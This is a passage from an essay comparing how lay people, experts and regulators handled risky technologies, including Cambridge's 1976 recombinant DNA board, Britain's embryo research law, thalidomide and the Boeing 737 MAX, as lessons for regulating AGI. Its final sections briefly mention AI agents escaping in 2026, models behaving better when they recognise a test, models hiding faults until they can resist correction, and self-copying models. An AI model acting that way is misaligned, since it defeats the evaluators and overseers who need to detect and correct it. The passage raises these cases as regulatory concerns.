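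The later delay in the Philippines is easier to blame on regulation. Government specialists approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and for planting in 2021, and regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had also found it safe to eat. Farmers began growing it in 2022. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit. The judges thought scientists disagreed about its safety, and ordered a halt until the rice's developers proved it was safe and met every legal requirement.

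The Philippine Supreme Court had used similar reasoning to stop trials of a modified aubergine in 2015, but it withdrew that ruling the next year because the trials were already over. Organised groups brought both complaints and judges without scientific training decided them, with little involvement from ordinary Filipinos. The Court of Appeals put the burden of proof on the developers but never said what evidence would be enough. A developer told to prove that AGI is safe would face the same problem unless the law specified the tests or appointed someone qualified to choose them.

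## When lay people or public pressure improved safety: genetic engineering, embryo research, medicines and aircraft

The judges who stopped Golden Rice in the Philippines had to settle a scientific dispute from legal papers. In 1976, nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, including a nun, a nurse and a former mayor, considered a similar dispute about genetic engineering, but they had months to question the scientists. They allowed the research and added safeguards. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, the historian Luis Campos says people who hear the story today may have AI in mind.

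### The scientists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another, a method called recombinant DNA. They often copied the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that it would be a disaster if such a virus caused cancer in people.

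In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out what they agreed in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, which was graded on four levels. Workers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and didn't eat or drink at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also needed bacteria too weak to multiply outside a laboratory. Some work had to wait, including copying genes from highly dangerous germs. The rules would start strict and change as scientists learned more.

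Lawyers had warned the scientists the evening before about lawsuits and government regulators, and Fredrickson thinks the warning made them more determined to agree. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The restrictions did not loosen much until the end of 1978.

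The biochemist Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, explained in a 1977 talk that scientists obeyed the NIH's rules because they could lose their grants if they didn't (reprinted in House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). Some destroyed material they had already made because the NIH's 1976 guidelines prohibited it. The guidelines didn't bind private companies, which, like frontier AI developers today, had no such grants to lose.

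Asilomar is a good example of experts restraining themselves, and people still hold it up as a model of scientific self-regulation (Hurlbut, 2025, *Taking responsibility*). But nearly everyone who voted there wanted to do the research. In an open letter, a left-wing group called Science for the People told the participants that they couldn't make such decisions without the public.

### The citizens of Cambridge

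Harvard planned a laboratory for genetic engineering experiments at P3, the second strictest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment, and some of its own biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, called a public hearing in June 1976 and told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations lay people wouldn't know, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). The city council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports, and later extended it by three months.

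The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He decided against appointing scientists because they disagreed with each other and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. His letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), lists the board's members, who included a structural engineer, a specialist in infectious diseases and the city's health commissioner, as well as the nun, the nurse and the former mayor. None of them did genetic research, but several had relevant training, so the board was not a random sample of the public.

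The board could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and demand reports from Harvard and MIT. Its only question was whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, and it left aside the philosophy of genetic engineering. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some additions.

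The council made nearly all of this law in February by nine votes to none. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required institutions to:

- write a safety manual and train everyone in the laboratory;
- include a technician and a city-approved outsider on their own biohazards committees;
- use specially weakened bacteria in all P3 experiments;
- check the bacteria for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics;
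- try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies;
- investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.

The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments and created a city committee to inspect laboratories. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close it.

The board borrowed most of these ideas. The extra restrictions came from other groups that had studied the research, the Harvard Crimson reported at the time. The ordinance also followed the federal guidelines as the NIH amended them, so the city didn't have to keep rewriting its technical rules. But if the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the change needed the city committee's approval. The citizens' main contribution was to judge whether the experts' precautions were enough and to add more where they had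 doubts.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said its members had educated themselves and shown sober judgement. Singer, who supported the research, thought the board's report must quiet doubts about the public's ability to handle complex technical issues.

### What followed in Cambridge

It is hard to show that the ordinance prevented any harm, because the danger was much smaller than people had feared. Infectious disease specialists came to agree almost unanimously that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonise a healthy gut, and that adding a little foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. According to Cambridge Day, the research has caused no known public health crisis in Cambridge or anywhere else, including places with weaker rules. The case is therefore better evidence that lay people can decide sensibly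 about a technical risk than that their extra rules made anyone safer.

The restrictions did slow some research. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge did not allow experiments he wanted to do, although the NIH did. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took important experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, to avoid delay. The geneticist George Church, who worked with Gilbert, later told the Crimson that people had argued almost entirely about accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse. The board could hardly have corrected this, since the city had asked it about the safety of proposed research.

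Oversight also weakened once people stopped worrying. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and by 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to operate properly. The repeal came to light in 1980, when a company called Biogen wanted to open a laboratory and wrote to the city.

Biogen helped the city write a new ordinance that covered companies, although it could have used the mistake to avoid regulation. It accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees. It objected mainly to yearly permit reviews, because the city might close a plant that Biogen had spent millions of dollars building. In June 1982 a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the organism was harmless, but the company's president still had to answer questions from the city and sampled water from the sewers.

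The Genetics Institute, a rival firm, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Its founder told residents he would swallow anything made in the laboratory, but this did not reassure them. The city considered a ban, and the company gave up on Somerville. After another dispute in Boston, it moved to Cambridge in 1982. Scheffler concludes that companies came to prefer strict but predictable rules to places where a frightened public might stop them at any time. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and Cambridge Day reports 130 firms with permits in Cambridge alone. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, likewise argue that the ordinance helped keep the industry in the city.

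This is evidence against the claim that local rules drive work elsewhere, but Cambridge had the advantage of being close to Harvard and MIT, which Biogen's advisers wanted and most places can't offer. Scheffler notes that Californian firms, which had more towns to choose from, often picked those with lenient rules.

### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now keep human embryos alive outside the body, and researchers wanted to study them. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise on the law. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. One member, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, taught the others how an embryo grows.

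Scientists could describe each stage of that growth, but the committee could not determine by experiment when an embryo deserves protection. In 1984 a majority recommended allowing research under licence until 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all research on embryos.

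The limit is a proxy rule because it is based on an embryo's age in days, not on anything that makes an embryo morally important. Warnock wanted a number so that everyone would know whether a researcher had broken the law. An expert would have had to interpret a rule such as "until the embryo can feel pain" in every case.

Parliament nearly banned the research anyway. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill that would have ended it, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and doctors set up a voluntary licensing body, and supporters spent the next five years explaining how the research might prevent miscarriage and inherited disease. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it, with the 14-day limit.

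The resulting law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, created an authority (the HFEA) to license clinics and research. Its chair can't be a doctor or anyone who has worked with embryos outside the body or helped to fund such research. People from those groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members, so specialists are always represented but can't outvote everyone else. *The human tissue authority*, a schedule to a later British law, similarly requires at least half of that regulator's members to have no professional interest in what it regulates.

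The board has help with the technical work. It delegates licensing to a specialised committee and a panel of staff, according to HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026). When scientists proposed using a donor's egg to stop mothers passing on diseases of the mitochondria (structures that supply cells with energy), the authority had an expert panel review the safety evidence four times between 2011 and 2016. It also consulted the public on whether the technique was acceptable, and Parliament voted to allow it in 2015. Doctors in Newcastle announced the first eight births in 2025.

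The authority's clearest safety success was reducing births of twins and triplets, the greatest health risk of IVF because such babies are often born too early. Clinics used to transfer several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy. An expert group recommended transferring one embryo to most patients, and the authority set clinics a limit on multiple births and tightened it over several years. Multiple births fell from about a quarter of IVF births in 2008 to 6% in 2019. Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, since freezing methods improved and other countries saw falls too.

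Its inspections have a weaker record. In 2002 a white couple in Leeds had black twins after a clinic used the wrong man's sperm, and an official review criticised the regulator as well as the clinic. In 2007 the authority searched two clinics run by a well-known London doctor, on the day the BBC broadcast a programme about him, and a court later found that it had obtained the warrants unlawfully. Patients' groups and doctors also complain that clinics sell expensive extra treatments with little evidence that they work. The authority publishes ratings of these treatments but has no power to control their prices or to fine a clinic. A lay majority didn't prevent any of these failures, but none of them happened because lay members misunderstood embryology.

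The 14-day limit barely restricted researchers for a quarter of a century, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Two teams came close in 2016, growing embryos for 12 or 13 days. Many scientists now want a longer limit so that they can study why pregnancies fail, and in late 2024 the authority proposed 28 days. Opponents see this as proof that researchers will move any limit once they are able to exceed it. Department of Health officials argued in an earlier review of the law that scientific breakthroughs and public confidence "go hand in hand". Britain's research survived a hostile vote in Parliament, which supports their claim, but when to stop is still a moral question, as it was in 1984.

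### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. One of her first tasks was to review thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. After a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress had passed a law in 1938 that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

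Kelsey kept objecting that the evidence was inadequate. The manufacturer pressed her constantly and sent more material, but she found none of it reliable, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that it affected more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, compared with an estimated 17 in the United States. The American cases happened because the company had given doctors samples to test on patients and some women had obtained the drug abroad.

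Legislators had required companies to prove that their drugs were safe, and Kelsey, a specialist who worked for the public, decided whether they had done so. She didn't know that thalidomide harmed unborn babies, but the law let her refuse to approve it because the company hadn't supplied enough evidence that it was safe.

Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices and marketing. Industry lobbying had blocked his bill, according to Capital & Main. On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page, and that October Congress passed the bill unanimously. Drugs already had to be safe, and the new law also required proof that they work, as FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts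 and left the experts to design them.

Critics point out that the 1962 law produced by public outrage over thalidomide addressed a different problem. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster and has caused more deaths by keeping good drugs off the market. They are right that an older law had already stopped thalidomide from going on sale in the United States. But the 1962 law also ended automatic approval after 60 days and gave the FDA control over experimental drugs, and most of thalidomide's American victims had been exposed to it as an experimental drug.

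The best-known attempt to measure the cost is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). It found that patients lost much more in benefits from effective drugs than they saved on useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. Peltzman's figures, reproduced in teaching notes from Stanford University, show that the number of new drugs fell sharply.

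| Period | New chemical drugs a year |
|---|---|
| 1951–1954 | 39 |
| 1955–1958 | 42 |
| 1959–1962 | 44 |
| 1963–1966 | 17 |
| 1967–1970 | 15 |

The four-year averages hide an earlier decline in the yearly count, from about 60 in 1959 to under 30 in 1962, so the law can't have caused the whole fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which didn't yet require proof that drugs worked. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. So something besides the American law was making new drugs harder to find, though the law seems to have made the problem considerably worse.

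The FDA had expert panels examine more than 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. This makes it hard to believe what Peltzman also argued, that few useless drugs had been on sale before 1962 because doctors soon stopped prescribing them. Useless drugs can also harm patients who take them in place of ones that work.

Neither side has a good count of the lives lost or saved. FDA officials attacked Peltzman's results at Senate hearings, according to a sympathetic profile, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), and argued that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Delay still does harm. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits". The victims of a harmful drug can appear on television, but nobody can identify the patients whom a missing drug would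 have saved. A regulator therefore has more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one, and an AGI regulator would have the same bias towards delay.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor made a program called MCAS push the nose down again and again while the pilots tried to pull it up.

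Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. The program relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the pilots' manual didn't need to mention the program.

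The FAA employs aviation specialists, but it had long let manufacturers' staff approve much of their own companies' work on its behalf. About 45 FAA employees oversaw some 1,500 such staff at Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds, and key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. Most of these facts come from a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House transport committee, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

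Boeing's employees knew more about the aircraft than anyone in government, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the crashes. Those employees worked for a company that was racing its European rival, Airbus, and wanted to avoid expensive pilot training. The FAA had the authority to stop Boeing but too few people to see what it was doing.

Delegation alone doesn't make flying dangerous. Under much the same system, American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without a death in an accident. Aircraft are too complicated for a government to check every part, and delegation had worked well on designs that both sides understood. It failed on new software whose danger Boeing had underestimated, when the company had strong commercial reasons to make the changes look small.

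Congress had made the problem worse by encouraging delegation for years to speed up approvals. Three weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law extending the practice. After the crash, FAA specialists estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

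After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and European regulators followed. The FAA said on March 12 that it saw no basis for grounding the plane. President Trump announced an American grounding the next day, after new satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. He had no training in aeronautics, but he was under public pressure that the agency had resisted. The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act.

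Relatives of the dead then lobbied Congress, which in December 2020 required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf. Even after these changes, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not put back four bolts. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build.

The closest equivalent for AGI is a developer that chooses and pays the evaluator of its own models, as some current proposals would allow. An AI evaluator would have less knowledge and evidence to draw on than the FAA did, because engineers know how a stabiliser moves an aircraft and a flight recorder shows what went wrong afterwards.

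### The six cases compared

These four cases differ from the two on nuclear power and modified crops in what non-experts had to judge and in how soon anyone could discover a mistake.

| Case | Were non-experts judging values or engineering? | Could people see harm early? | Could they undo mistakes? | Did the regulator have its own specialists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering in Cambridge | Both, with federal guidelines to start from | Partly, by monitoring laboratory workers | The rules, yes; an escaped germ, perhaps not | Few, but it could hire them and borrow federal rules |
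| Embryo research | Mostly values | Yes for patients; moral harm can't be measured | Parliament could change the limit | Yes, alongside lay members |
| Medicines | Values: who must prove what | Often, in trials; rare effects appear later | A drug can be withdrawn, but injuries last | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Values: how far to trust the manufacturer | Yes, after the first crash | Aircraft can be grounded and repaired | Yes, but too few |
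| Nuclear power | Both, including whether coal was worse | Accidents, yes; deaths from coal smoke, hardly | Closed reactors are hard to reopen | Yes, but German politicians went further than they advised |
| Modified crops | Mostly engineering: whether the crops were safe | No harm to eaters appeared; the cost of delay was hard to see | Permits can be revoked, but lost years can't be recovered | Yes, but ministers and judges overrode them |

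Non-experts did best when they decided how much caution to require and publicly employed specialists supplied the facts. They did worst when they replaced the specialists' judgement of a physical danger with their own, as with crops, or overlooked the danger of the alternative, as with coal. But these are six famous cases, which people remember partly because they are useful in arguments, and less famous ones might show a different pattern. Cambridge is also an exception to this division of work, since its citizens assessed technical evidence for four months and did it well.

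AGI involves both kinds of judgement, and even specialists often can't settle the engineering questions, such as whether a model would evade its developer's control. The Cambridge board could start from detailed federal guidelines that scientists had argued over for more than a year. A lay board on AGI would find company frameworks and an American testing standard that the government has kept secret, but no agreed scale for measuring danger.

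Some harm from AGI would be visible early. The agents' escape in 2026 served as a warning before anyone was hurt. The first 737 MAX crash could also have served as a warning, though only after people had died. But unlike aircraft, some AI models behave better when they recognise a test. A model that hides a fault until it is powerful enough to resist correction would give regulators no reliable early sign.

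Whether people could undo a mistake depends on where the model is. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its users within hours, faster than any airline could empty all its planes. But nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded, and it may be impossible to shut down one that has copied itself to other computers. A mistake with AGI could therefore be harder to undo than one in any of the six cases, including the escape of a germ from a laboratory, because the bacteria that people in Cambridge feared could barely survive outside the lab.

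Governments employ some specialists who test frontier models, but in Britain and the United States those specialists can't block a release. Kelsey could refuse thalidomide because she had the training to see that the evidence was inadequate, the manufacturer didn't pay her, and the law kept the drug off sale while she objected. No official in charge of frontier AI in the United States is in that position yet.
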